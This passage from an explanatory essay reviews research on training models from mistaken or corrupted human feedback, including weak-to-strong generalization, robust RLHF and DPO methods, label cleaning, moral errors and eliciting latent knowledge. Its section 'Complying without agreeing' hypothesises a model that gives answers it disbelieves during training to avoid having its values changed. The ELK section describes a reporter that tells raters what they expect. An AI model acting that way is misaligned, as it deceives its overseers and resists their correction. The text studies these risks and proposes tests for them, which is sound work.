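Burns and colleagues also varied the kind of mistake while keeping the teacher's accuracy the same. They trained simple classifiers, a teacher and a student, on the internal activity of a language model as it processed science questions. The teacher received only part of this activity and the student received all of it, so the student could reproduce anything the teacher did. The student hardly improved on the teacher. When the labels were instead made equally inaccurate by flipping correct ones at random, the student was far more accurate than its labels. They then added random flips to a teacher's labels. The student was about as accurate as that teacher, so it had removed the random errors but kept the teacher's own.

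A student model can average out mistakes it can't predict, such as a tired rater's slips on the loan question. But it can learn predictable mistakes as though they were part of the task. Raters who believe that silence cancels a debt make mistakes of this kind, because their labels are easy to predict from the question.

In another test, the researchers made the teacher's mistakes trivial to predict by stating its verdict in every prompt as an opinion, then asking for the student's view. Recovery fell from around 20% to 0.2%. The student had apparently learned to repeat the stated opinion, much as a model trained on biased comparisons learns to agree with the user.

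Encouragingly, larger students agreed with their teacher's mistakes less often than smaller ones did, although all of them had been trained to match its labels. Burns and colleagues warn against relying on this trend. A large model has had far more practice predicting people than predicting a small model's mistakes, and it can probably predict which excuses a person would accept about as easily as it can judge whether they are sound.

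They also tried to make the student trust itself more. Each training target became a mixture:

target = (1 − α) × teacher's label + α × student's own verdict.

Suppose the teacher gives an 80% probability that the excuse about the loan is valid, while the student's prediction leans against it and so counts as 0. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, and training moves the student further towards its own prediction. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this method raised the typical recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. But the method can only help if the student's initial prediction is better than the label. A student that had learned to accept the excuse from human writing would override correct labels in the same way.

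EleutherAI found that the method beat ordinary training on 16 of 21 datasets, but the improvement wasn't consistent enough to rule out chance. Burns and colleagues had also seen little benefit when the student was not much larger than its teacher. EleutherAI then tried discarding the labels that disagreed most with predictions based on the student's internal activity, but this gave worse results than keeping them.

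### Moral judgements without human labels

If a model already knows what people mean by "harmless" or "wrong", its trainers might not need anyone's labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, describe a method called Internal Coherence Maximization, which has a model label a set of examples so that the labels fit together. It looks for the labels with the highest value of

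α × (how well the model predicts each label from all the others) − (number of contradictions).

The first term is a sum of log-probabilities, weighted by α. In one illustration, the model must mark four claims as true or false: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that honesty is more harmless than lying, and two similar claims about cheating on software tests and writing correct code. Logic requires only that one claim in each pair be true, but preferring honesty and correct code scores higher than preferring lying and cheating because it fits what the model has learned about the word "harmless". The search starts with a few random labels, usually eight, then adds and revises labels one at a time. Even when all the starting labels were wrong, accuracy fell only moderately.

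On a test of common misconceptions, a model trained on these labels scored 90.9%, compared with 92.0% for one trained on the correct answers. On comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness, it scored 68.0%, compared with 65.5% for one trained on human labels. But each human label came from one person, while the test counted the majority view of four people as correct. The method therefore matched the majority view better than single raters did, which doesn't help when the majority is wrong.

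Wen and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, also labelled 5,000 comparisons this way and used them to train a reward model and then an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched one trained with Anthropic's human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. Another Anthropic reward model scored the assistants, and it presumably relied heavily on human labels too.

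The method fails when the labels depend on something the model couldn't guess. The researchers invented a rater who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and the model's labels matched that preference no better than chance. A moral truth that few people had ever written about might be equally hard to draw out of a model.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applied the method to moral questions, using four open models that had only learned to predict text. On Norm Bank, a collection of everyday moral judgements by crowdworkers, the models' labels were at least 81% accurate. On ETHICS, the method raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 65% to 86% on commonsense morality, from about 58% to 80% on duties and justice, and from 52% to 60% on utilitarianism. On most of these tasks, models fine-tuned on their own labels did about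 as well as models fine-tuned on human labels.

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the poor results on utilitarianism to the difficulty of weighing consequences for different people. But the example they print doesn't require such weighing. It asks whether an afternoon of hide and seek is more pleasant if it makes a little brother giggle or if it tires him out for a nap. Perhaps the model had fewer cues for choosing between the options when both were pleasant.

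They also trained a reward model on about 199,000 Norm Bank examples labelled without human annotators. Its accuracy was 71–75%, close to that of a reward model trained on human labels. The policy trained with it won 71.7% of comparisons against the policy trained with the human-label reward model. It is odd that a reward model that was no more accurate produced a clearly better policy, so the win rate may partly reflect style.

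These results suggest that a model can recover widely shared moral judgements even if it later receives poor labels. They are weaker evidence about disputed ones. ETHICS recruited English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain, and excluded ambiguous questions on which too few of them agreed. If most people were wrong about whether silence cancels a debt, the mistake would be in both the text the model learned from and the benchmark, and a model that reproduced it would be marked correct.

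### Treating suspect labels as outliers

Trainers can also try to limit the influence of bad labels. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, propose R³M, which gives every comparison its own correction term, δ:

P(chosen answer preferred) = σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) + δ).

A large δ lets the model explain a strange label as a quirk of the rater, without changing the scores. To stop it from explaining everything this way, the training loss adds a charge of λ for each unit of δ. The best value for each comparison is

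δ = max(log(1/λ − 1) − [r(chosen) − r(rejected)], 0).

With λ at 0.1, log(1/λ − 1) is 2.20, so δ is zero when the chosen answer leads by at least 2.20 points and otherwise makes up the difference. No label can therefore push on the scores with a strength above 0.1. In the earlier example, where repayment led by two points, a correct label pushed with strength 0.12 and a reversed one with 0.88. Under R³M both push with strength 0.1, so the scores move toward the answer that more labels favor.

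It wins by more than it would in ordinary training. If nothing else limits the scores, the formula gives these leads for repayment over the excuse:

| Labels for repayment | Ordinary training | R³M with λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.20 | 4.49 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 2.64 |
| 40% | −0.41 | −2.64 |

A narrow majority becomes a confident preference, whether or not the majority is right.

Bukharin and colleagues prove that their method recovers the true rewards if the number of wrong labels grows more slowly than the dataset. For example, if 10,000 comparisons contain 100 errors, a million might contain 1,000, so the share of errors falls from 1% to 0.1%. But if a fixed proportion of raters hold a mistaken belief, the number of wrong labels it causes grows as fast as the dataset.

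The experiments are somewhat more encouraging than the theorem. On three simulated robot tasks, R³M beat standard training under every kind of error the researchers tried. One kind came from short-sighted raters, who gave too much weight to the end of each clip. This bias is consistent, so the method gives some help with more than random errors, though beating standard training doesn't mean it removed the bias. R³M also improved on ordinary DPO in dialogue and summarisation, with Claude 3 as the judge.

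### Limiting the damage from a set number of flips

In October 2026, Yang, Xu and Lai, who had analysed how flipped labels add up in DPO, published a defence in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*. They assume that an attacker has reversed at most K labels, and they remove the K comparisons whose reversal would affect training most, without trying to work out which labels are wrong. In their simplified model of DPO, this effect depends on how different the two answers are and not on which one won, so the trainer can calculate it from the corrupted data. A gentler version reduces the weight of these comparisons instead of removing them.

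Suppose an attacker can flip 1,000 labels in a dataset of 100,000, and that 1,000 of the comparisons would each have an effect of 1 if flipped, while the rest would each have an effect of 0.4. Without the defence, the attacker could shift training by up to 1,000. The defence reduces that maximum to 400 by removing the 1,000 most influential comparisons, most or all of which may have been correct. If K is too high, the trainer discards good data unnecessarily, and if it is too low, the guarantee no longer holds.

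The guarantee limits how far the policy can be from the one the labels would have produced without the attack. This is the right aim if the original labels were good. If honest raters were already wrong about debts, a successful defence keeps the policy close to one that repeats their mistake. Nobody could choose a sensible value of K for sincere moral errors, either.

### Comparing similar examples

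People make more mistakes on some questions than on others, and many older methods for handling bad labels ignore this. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, May 2026) presents *SelectiveRM*, a method that lets the chance of an error depend on the example. It matches the reward model's predictions to the recorded ratings of similar texts. A match gets a higher penalty if the texts differ in meaning or if the prediction differs from the rating. The trainer decides what share of the data must be matched, and the method leaves out the remainder with the highest penalties.

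If eight of ten nearly identical questions about forgotten loans are labelled for repayment and two for the excuse, requiring 80% of the labels to match would tend to leave out the two for the excuse. If eight favoured the excuse instead, the same requirement would tend to leave out the two correct labels.

Pan and colleagues also used an automatic tool to look for suspicious labels in public datasets. It flagged 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF but only 6% in UltraFeedback. The HH-RLHF figure probably overstates the errors. It covers 321,600 labels, twice the number of comparisons, so the researchers seem to have labelled each answer separately as good or bad. A good answer that lost to a better one would then look mislabelled. The UltraFeedback figure may understate the errors, because language models supplied the ratings and may have been consistent without being correct. When Argilla made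 a reasonable change to how the ratings were combined, about half of the preferred answers changed.

### Reversing the least-supported labels

Trainers can also change the labels they distrust. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the comparisons in a different order, and averaged their reward margins for every pair. The average was negative for about a quarter of the pairs, meaning that the models on average scored the rejected answer higher even after training on labels marking it as worse.

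They then sorted the pairs by this average, split them into ten equal groups and trained a new reward model on each. Models trained on either of the two groups with the lowest averages did worse than guessing on the test pairs. Reversing the labels in those groups and training again improved performance. That improvement is almost automatic, because a model that ranks 40% of pairs correctly would rank about 60% correctly if all its preferences were reversed. The more informative result is that the researchers could use the models' average to find these harmful labels.

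Reversing labels helped here but did the most damage in Wu's experiment, because the two experiments changed different labels. Wu reversed labels on close calls, while Wang and colleagues reversed labels that the models had not learned to match. In one printed example, the answer marked as better scored an average of 5.86 points below the other. GPT-4 agreed with the original label in only 16% of the 500 least-supported validation pairs, so reversing those labels would have made about 84% of them match GPT-4's choices.

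Close calls are the pairs with an average near zero, such as two equally sensible replies asking a user what kind of running they have in mind. GPT-4 agreed with 54% of those labels, and Wang and colleagues preferred to soften them to keep the model from becoming confident either way. Wu reversed every label among the closest 30% of pairs, without evidence that the labels were wrong. With agreement at 54%, reversing the labels should have done little harm, so Wu's larger group probably included many pairs in which one answer was slightly better.

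All ten models learned from the same raters, so their agreement can't reveal a mistake that most of those raters made. If 1,200 of 2,000 labels on forgotten loans wrongly favoured the excuse, the models would probably match those labels and treat the other 800 as errors. Reversing the 800 would make all 2,000 labels wrong, up from 60%.

### Why the data can't settle it alone

Better mathematics wouldn't remove this problem. Suppose the debt still stands and 60% of raters wrongly think it has lapsed. In a second case, the debt has lapsed and 40% of raters wrongly think it still stands. Both cases produce the same labels, with 60% of raters saying the debt has lapsed. A method that uses only the labels must give the same answer in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them.

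A trainer needs further information or assumptions to choose between the two worlds. Most methods assume that the majority is right, which selects the world where the debt has lapsed. A trainer could also assume that errors are irregular, so that a mistake about one subject doesn't recur in related ones. Labels about borrowed books, broken promises and unpaid bills might then outweigh the mostly wrong labels about forgotten loans. This works only if the method treats these subjects as similar, and it fails if the raters believe in general that silence cancels obligations.

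The remaining option is to check the labels against a reference that the trainer trusts more than the raters. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4 to clean the data they tested their reward models on. The proposed penalty on agreement requires someone to say which of the user's beliefs are false. EleutherAI likewise concludes that developers would need something more reliable than ordinary human supervision to check a student's improvement over its teachers. A student that corrects its labels is in effect using its earlier training as the reference.

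A model may be a poor reference in the cases where it needs correcting. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted errors in good answers, for example by cutting the condition from a database command so that it would erase every account. They asked models to repair the answers with and without feedback from a simulated user. In 205 cases the main model fixed the error only when it had the feedback. A stronger model then compared the two versions, with ties allowed, and preferred the repaired one just 54.6% of the time. It preferred the repaired version 80.9% of the time in cases where a smaller model had needed the feedback, which were presumably easier to judge.

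On feedback from real conversations, the corresponding figures were 34% and 54%. These are less certain, because the automatic check for whether a repair had worked often disagreed with human annotators. Still, a developer who used a model to filter out users' mistaken feedback could easily discard some of the feedback that would improve the model most. In the moral case, that feedback might be an unfamiliar but correct objection.

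### Complying without agreeing

A model may also judge a label to be wrong and go along with it. In reinforcement learning the reward depends on the answer, so an answer written to satisfy the grader gets the same reward as a sincere one. An assistant that expected its raters to excuse the debt could excuse it during training and recommend repayment elsewhere. Its training answers would look like those of a model that had copied the raters' mistake. Burns and colleagues set this possibility aside by assuming that models trained only to predict text don't pursue long-term goals. That assumption is less safe for models that have since learned to reason at length about their tasks.

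Even in ordinary conversation, a model's agreement is weak evidence of what it would otherwise conclude. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) applied social pressure to models on 2,000 questions from ETHICS and measured whether their answers moved towards the benchmark's answer or away from it. The models complied with pressure in both directions. But a model can give way under pressure without any plan, while one that complied to protect its values would have to reason about the effects of training.

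Suppose a model in training writes in its reasoning that the debt still stands, but that recommending repayment would earn a low score and training might then weaken its honesty. So it gives the excuse instead. A model with bad values could use the same reasoning to protect them.

A single episode of this kind wouldn't show how common such reasoning is, or that the reasoning caused the answer, since the model might have given the same excuse without it. It also wouldn't show that complying protected anything. If the grader rewarded the excuse, training would make similar answers more likely, so a model that gave false answers to preserve its honesty could end up less honest.

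An experiment with deliberately wrong labels could test whether a model learns a mistake or only complies with it during training. Researchers would choose moral questions on which the model's answers reliably contradict the labels before training, train it on those labels, and then ask similar questions in two settings, one that looks like further training and one that looks like ordinary use. If the model had learned the mistake, it should repeat it in both settings, but if it had only complied, it should repeat it in the first and return to its earlier answers in the second. Repeating the experiment with correct labels that contradict the model's earlier answers would show whether the same habit also prevents training from correcting a model's own mistakes.

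## How far the results apply to mistaken moral feedback

The results of the corruption experiments also apply to sincere mistakes on the same comparisons, as long as training uses only the labels. The smallest amounts of corruption in the attack experiments are a poor guide to sincere mistakes, because honest raters don't choose their errors for their effect on the model.

Corrupted and mistaken feedback are equivalent only if a developer looks at nothing but the labels. The developer can delete votes from an account that behaves oddly, but thousands of users who each approve of an excuse for not repaying a debt look like satisfied customers.

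### When nearly everyone is wrong

In the corruption experiments, researchers altered some labels and treated the rest as correct. They couldn't treat the rest as correct if nearly all raters shared a mistake. In a 1958 Gallup poll, for example, only 4% of Americans approved of marriage between white and Black people. Most Americans now think the majority was badly wrong.

Suppose a company had collected preference comparisons that year on 400 questions from engaged couples, with five raters for each. In each comparison, one answer supports the marriage and the other advises calling it off. If the raters had matched the poll, about 80 of the 2,000 labels would have favoured the supportive answer. An ordinary reward model trained on these labels would score the answer against the marriage log(0.96/0.04), or 3.18, points higher.

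The company might then try to clean its data. Mokhberian, Hopp and colleagues (2022), in *Noise Audits Improve Moral Foundation Classification*, tested two ways of cleaning moral labels. Their annotators had marked which moral concern, such as care or loyalty, a piece of text expressed, which is a different task from judging what is right. The first method discards the texts on which annotators disagree most, as measured by

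entropy = −Σ P log P,

where P is the share of labels in each category. Entropy is zero when all five annotators agree, 0.50 when one dissents and 0.67 when two do. If each of the 1958 raters had a 4% chance of dissenting, all five would condemn the marriage on about 326 of the 400 questions. Discarding the fifth of the questions with the most disagreement would therefore remove every correct label.

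The second method removes single labels that don't fit. For each label it calculates

silhouette = (b − a) / (the larger of a and b),

where a is the text's average distance from other texts with the same label and b is its average distance from texts with the nearest other label. Suppose the questions about these marriages lie at an average distance of 0.6 from texts labelled "wrong" and 0.9 from texts labelled "acceptable". A rater who marked one of them "acceptable" would get a score of −0.33, and a rater who marked it "wrong" would get +0.33. The method would again discard the dissenters.

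Mokhberian and colleagues tested their cleaning methods on three datasets, which contained tweets, news articles and Reddit comments. Removing the labels with the lowest silhouette scores improved accuracy on all three, whereas removing the same amount of data at random did not. Discarding contested texts clearly helped only with the tweets. However, the researchers set aside their test data after the cleaning, so the test data had been cleaned too, and they counted the majority label as correct. In the 1958 example, a model that condemned every marriage would match 96% of the original labels and 100% of the cleaned ones. Its accuracy would rise because the cleaning had removed the labels that were right.

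Mokhberian and colleagues recognize the risk of removing particular groups' labels, and suggest cleaning each group's data separately or prioritizing labels from minorities. This could help if the dissenters belonged to a group the company had recorded. Reducing the influence of outliers instead of deleting them would make the result worse here. With λ at 0.1, the R³M method would raise the condemning answer's lead from 3.18 to 5.48.

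### Mistakes that come with reasons

A randomly flipped label usually contradicts what a model has already learned from text, but a common moral mistake often agrees with it. Language models trained only on old text make this easy to see. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) asked Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text published before 1930, to complete sentences about moral questions. It called marriage between people of different races unsuccessful "because differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage". It also justified spanking children and executing murderers. The researchers sampled each answer repeatedly and favoured the most common position, so these were probably not rare outputs. They warn, though, that such a model can't establish what people of the time believed, because the surviving texts are an uneven record.

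*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained only on Polish text from before 1918. Given a newspaper phrase about "the Jewish question", the smaller model produced the stock figure of a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The larger one wrote in the style of a demographic study and invented statistics that contradicted one another. Raters might find the larger model's answer more persuasive because it looks like evidence. The prompt named the subject, and a neutral opening produced only a birth notice, so the experiment shows that the prejudice can appear but not how often it would.

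When the training text and the raters share a mistake, even good feedback has to change the policy more to correct it. If a policy gives the right answer 5% of the time, ideal RLHF with β at 0.5 would raise that to 50% only if about 81% of raters preferred the right answer. If the policy had started at 50%, any majority would have raised it above 50%. Strong models sometimes correct the mistakes of weaker teachers, but a model is less likely to correct its raters if it has learned the same mistake from text.

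Reasons can also make a mistake easier to correct. Talkie's argument against interracial marriage rests partly on a claim about how such marriages turn out, which evidence could show to be false, whereas a randomly flipped label has no claim to check. Old text also contains arguments against the views of its time, and a model might learn to give these more weight than the majority's arguments.

But the reasons people give for a moral judgement may not be what led them to it. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements from 1 to 9. When participants turned back to the first page to discuss their answers, a hidden slip of paper had come away, reversing the meaning of two statements. Someone who had agreed that large-scale government monitoring of e-mail should be forbidden now appeared to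 have agreed that it should be permitted.

Participants missed slightly more than half of the reversals, and 69% missed at least one. 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original position at least once. Participants were more likely to notice a reversal when their original rating was stronger, but they still missed 31% of the reversals of ratings at the ends of the scale. Those who said they had strong moral opinions in general were no better at noticing reversals than the others.

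Wu's participants missed even more swaps, but they were comparing unfamiliar AI-written answers and had no settled views to defend. Hall and colleagues' results suggest that explanations are a poor check on moral opinions too.

Some sincere moral labels may also be less stable than the word "belief" suggests. Asking the same question in several forms might expose labels that would reverse with different wording. Asking people to defend their recorded answers carries some risk. Wu cites later work in which undetected reversals of people's stated political attitudes changed how they intended to vote. If a labelling tool recorded the wrong choice and then asked for a justification, the labeller might come to hold the kind of mistaken view the tool was meant to detect.

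### Disagreement without a mistake

Reversing a correct label always creates an error, but two honest annotators can choose different answers without either being wrong. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several annotators judged each comparison. They disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of comparisons in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, even though the researchers didn't count cases where every annotator had at most a slight preference.

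They then read a sample of the disagreements and sorted them by cause, allowing more than one cause for each. Preferences about the level of detail contributed to 38% of the sampled disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Prompts with more than one sensible meaning contributed to 20% and 22%, and errors in the answers, such as invented facts, contributed to 14% and 24%. A few disagreements were about morality. For example, one prompt asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, and one answer listed some while the other said there were none.

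The question about the sister's loan could divide raters in the same way. One rater may imagine that she is short of money and too embarrassed to ask for it back, and another that she said at the time there was no hurry and later called it a gift. The user hasn't said which is true. If 70 raters choose repayment and 30 choose the excuse, the share of mistaken labels could be 30%, 70% or zero. Treating every minority label as an error would give a misleading estimate of how much of the data is corrupted.

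Reward models may lose information about annotator disagreement. In one of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on combined ratings from HelpSteer2 scored one answer above the other by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed, and by 1.34 points when they had strong preferences in opposite directions. A policy trained on those scores would learn to take a firm position on questions that divide annotators almost as readily as on questions where they agree. Sometimes the training data omits such disputed cases, as when the original release of HelpSteer2 left out samples with high disagreement.

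Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models to predict a spread of opinions instead of a single score, and these were better at identifying questions on which people disagreed. For the loan, such a model could lead an assistant to ask what the sister had said when she lent the money. But it couldn't show who was right once the facts were clear, because a 4% minority on interracial marriage would produce the same spread as a 4% rate of careless clicking.

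### Measuring damage without an answer key

If raters share a moral mistake, the test labels contain it too. Suppose a careful developer used held-out labels from the 1958 raters to choose between a reward model that condemned every interracial marriage and one that accepted them all. The developer would keep the model that condemned them.

Some mistakes are easier to recognise. Obi and colleagues found a prompt in HH-RLHF asking how to make society less beneficial to women, and the preferred answer helped by suggesting a change to the definition of a woman. Most readers would probably agree that this answer shouldn't have been preferred. Researchers can use clear cases like this to measure how a known moral error affects a model, but not to estimate how many of the remaining mistakes are ones that reviewers share with the raters.

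### Tracking what is right or predicting the raters

A model can score well in training by working out what is right or by predicting what its raters will say. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the difference with an imaginary AI that guards a diamond. A person watches the room through a camera and trains part of the AI, the "reporter", to answer questions about what is happening. One possible reporter, the "direct translator", puts everything the AI knows into human terms. Another, the "human simulator", answers with what a person watching the camera would believe. If a thief takes the diamond and makes the camera show a false picture, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

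In the loan example, the first kind of model would base its answer on whether the user still owes the money, and the second on which answer the raters will like. The two agree whenever the raters are right, but training favours the second kind when the raters make predictable mistakes. Suppose 100 of 10,000 labels are wrong and all of them follow a pattern. A model that always favours the right answer has an average loss of at least 0.056, which it reaches by giving that answer a probability of 99% every time. A model that also predicts the mistakes can bring its loss close to zero.

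Christiano and colleagues hope to make such errors rare enough not to matter. They think a reporter that needs only 10,000 examples to learn to be honest could tolerate an error rate well below 1 in 10,000. They suggest penalising an answer only when a person is confident that it is wrong, and finding the few labels with the most influence so that people can check or discard them. Neither idea would have helped much in 1958, when many raters would have been confident and the surprising labels were the correct ones. Their proposal to train an AI critic to point out how a person might be mistaken looks more promising for moral questions, because a critic can challenge the reasons behind a label.

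*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* deliberately focuses on facts that aren't "philosophically fraught", such as whether a diamond is in a room. An AI that predicts what will happen to the diamond must represent where it is, so an honest reporter has something to translate. It is less clear that a language model contains a single view about what the user morally owes, because it may have learned many people's views without settling on one. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* mentions earlier work in which models adapted their moral justifications to the apparent identity of the person asking. A model that predicted its evaluators' judgments would do this, but so would a model that had only learned how different groups write.

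Perfect labels wouldn't remove the problem. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that no feedback-based training method that depends only on an AI's behaviour can guarantee an honest AI. If the evaluators never make a mistake in training, honest answers and predictions of the evaluators' verdicts earn the same reward. The two differ only later, when the AI meets a question that the evaluators would get wrong. The theorem doesn't establish how often training will produce each kind of model, so that question is still open to experiment.

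### An experiment with settled cases

Researchers could start with 10,000 comparisons about everyday cases on which almost everyone agrees, such as returning lost property, repaying loans and keeping secrets. In 1,000 of them, the user has an obligation to someone who has never mentioned it. The researchers would train four separate models, reversing 0, 100, 500 and 900 of the labels on those 1,000 comparisons respectively. Every training prompt would include the same short statement that the raters think an obligation lapses if nobody complains.

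After training, they would give the models new cases and change the description. The last case uses a mistaken belief that never appeared in training:

| New case | Belief of the raters described | A model that tracks what is right | A model that has learned the false principle | A model that predicts the raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A loan the lender never mentions | Silence cancels obligations | Repay | Don't repay | Don't repay |
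| A loan the lender never mentions | Loans must be repaid | Repay | Don't repay | Repay |
| A found wallet whose owner wants it back | Finders may keep what they find | Return it | Return it | Keep it |

The researchers would also run the same tests on the original model and on the model trained with no reversed labels. Many assistants already tend to agree with users, so only the additional change as more labels are reversed would count as an effect of the mistaken feedback. Reversing the same number of labels at random across all 10,000 comparisons would show whether the effect depends on the reversals following a pattern that the model can predict.

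One weakness is that a model might predict its raters from the labels alone and ignore the description, which would make it look as though it had learned the false principle. Training with two groups of raters who hold different beliefs would make the description harder to ignore, but it would also reward the model for predicting raters, which is the behavior the researchers want to detect.

A more serious objection is that the cases in the answer key count as settled because nearly everyone agrees about them. A model could match the "tracks what is right" column every time by ignoring the raters in the description and predicting what most people, or the researchers, would say. The experiment could therefore show whether a model follows one mistaken group, but not whether it tracks what is right or only predicts what a wider public would say. Adding more settled cases wouldn't help, and the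 difference matters most when the wider public is wrong.

Finding another sign of honesty has proved difficult even in the diamond example. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes the main ideas among 197 proposals and a way each could fail. One idea was to reward a reporter whose answers change when the hidden state of the world changes, but a dishonest reporter could satisfy this by varying its answers at random.

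Models trained on old text partly answer the objection about the answer key, because researchers now reject some of the views that were common in that text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) lists several such models, whose training text ends between 1875 and 1930. Researchers could train one on sound labels about promises, debts and other matters that its period mostly judged well, leave out labels about marriage, and then ask it about interracial marriage. If the model became more accepting, the change would be hard to explain as predicting the majority view of its period. The researchers could then add mistaken labels on related subjects and measure how many it took to erase the improvement.

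Researchers would have to keep modern opinions out of the training labels, since even a hint of them could produce the same result. A current model instructed to answer as if it were 1930 wouldn't be suitable because, as Yakura and colleagues note, such instructions don't reliably remove later knowledge. A negative result would be hard to interpret, because the largest model on the list has only 13 billion parameters and might fail for lack of ability. A positive result would still depend on treating today's view of interracial marriage as the correct answer. It would be evidence that a model can get past a mistake shared by most of its sources, at least when later generations have already recognised the mistake.
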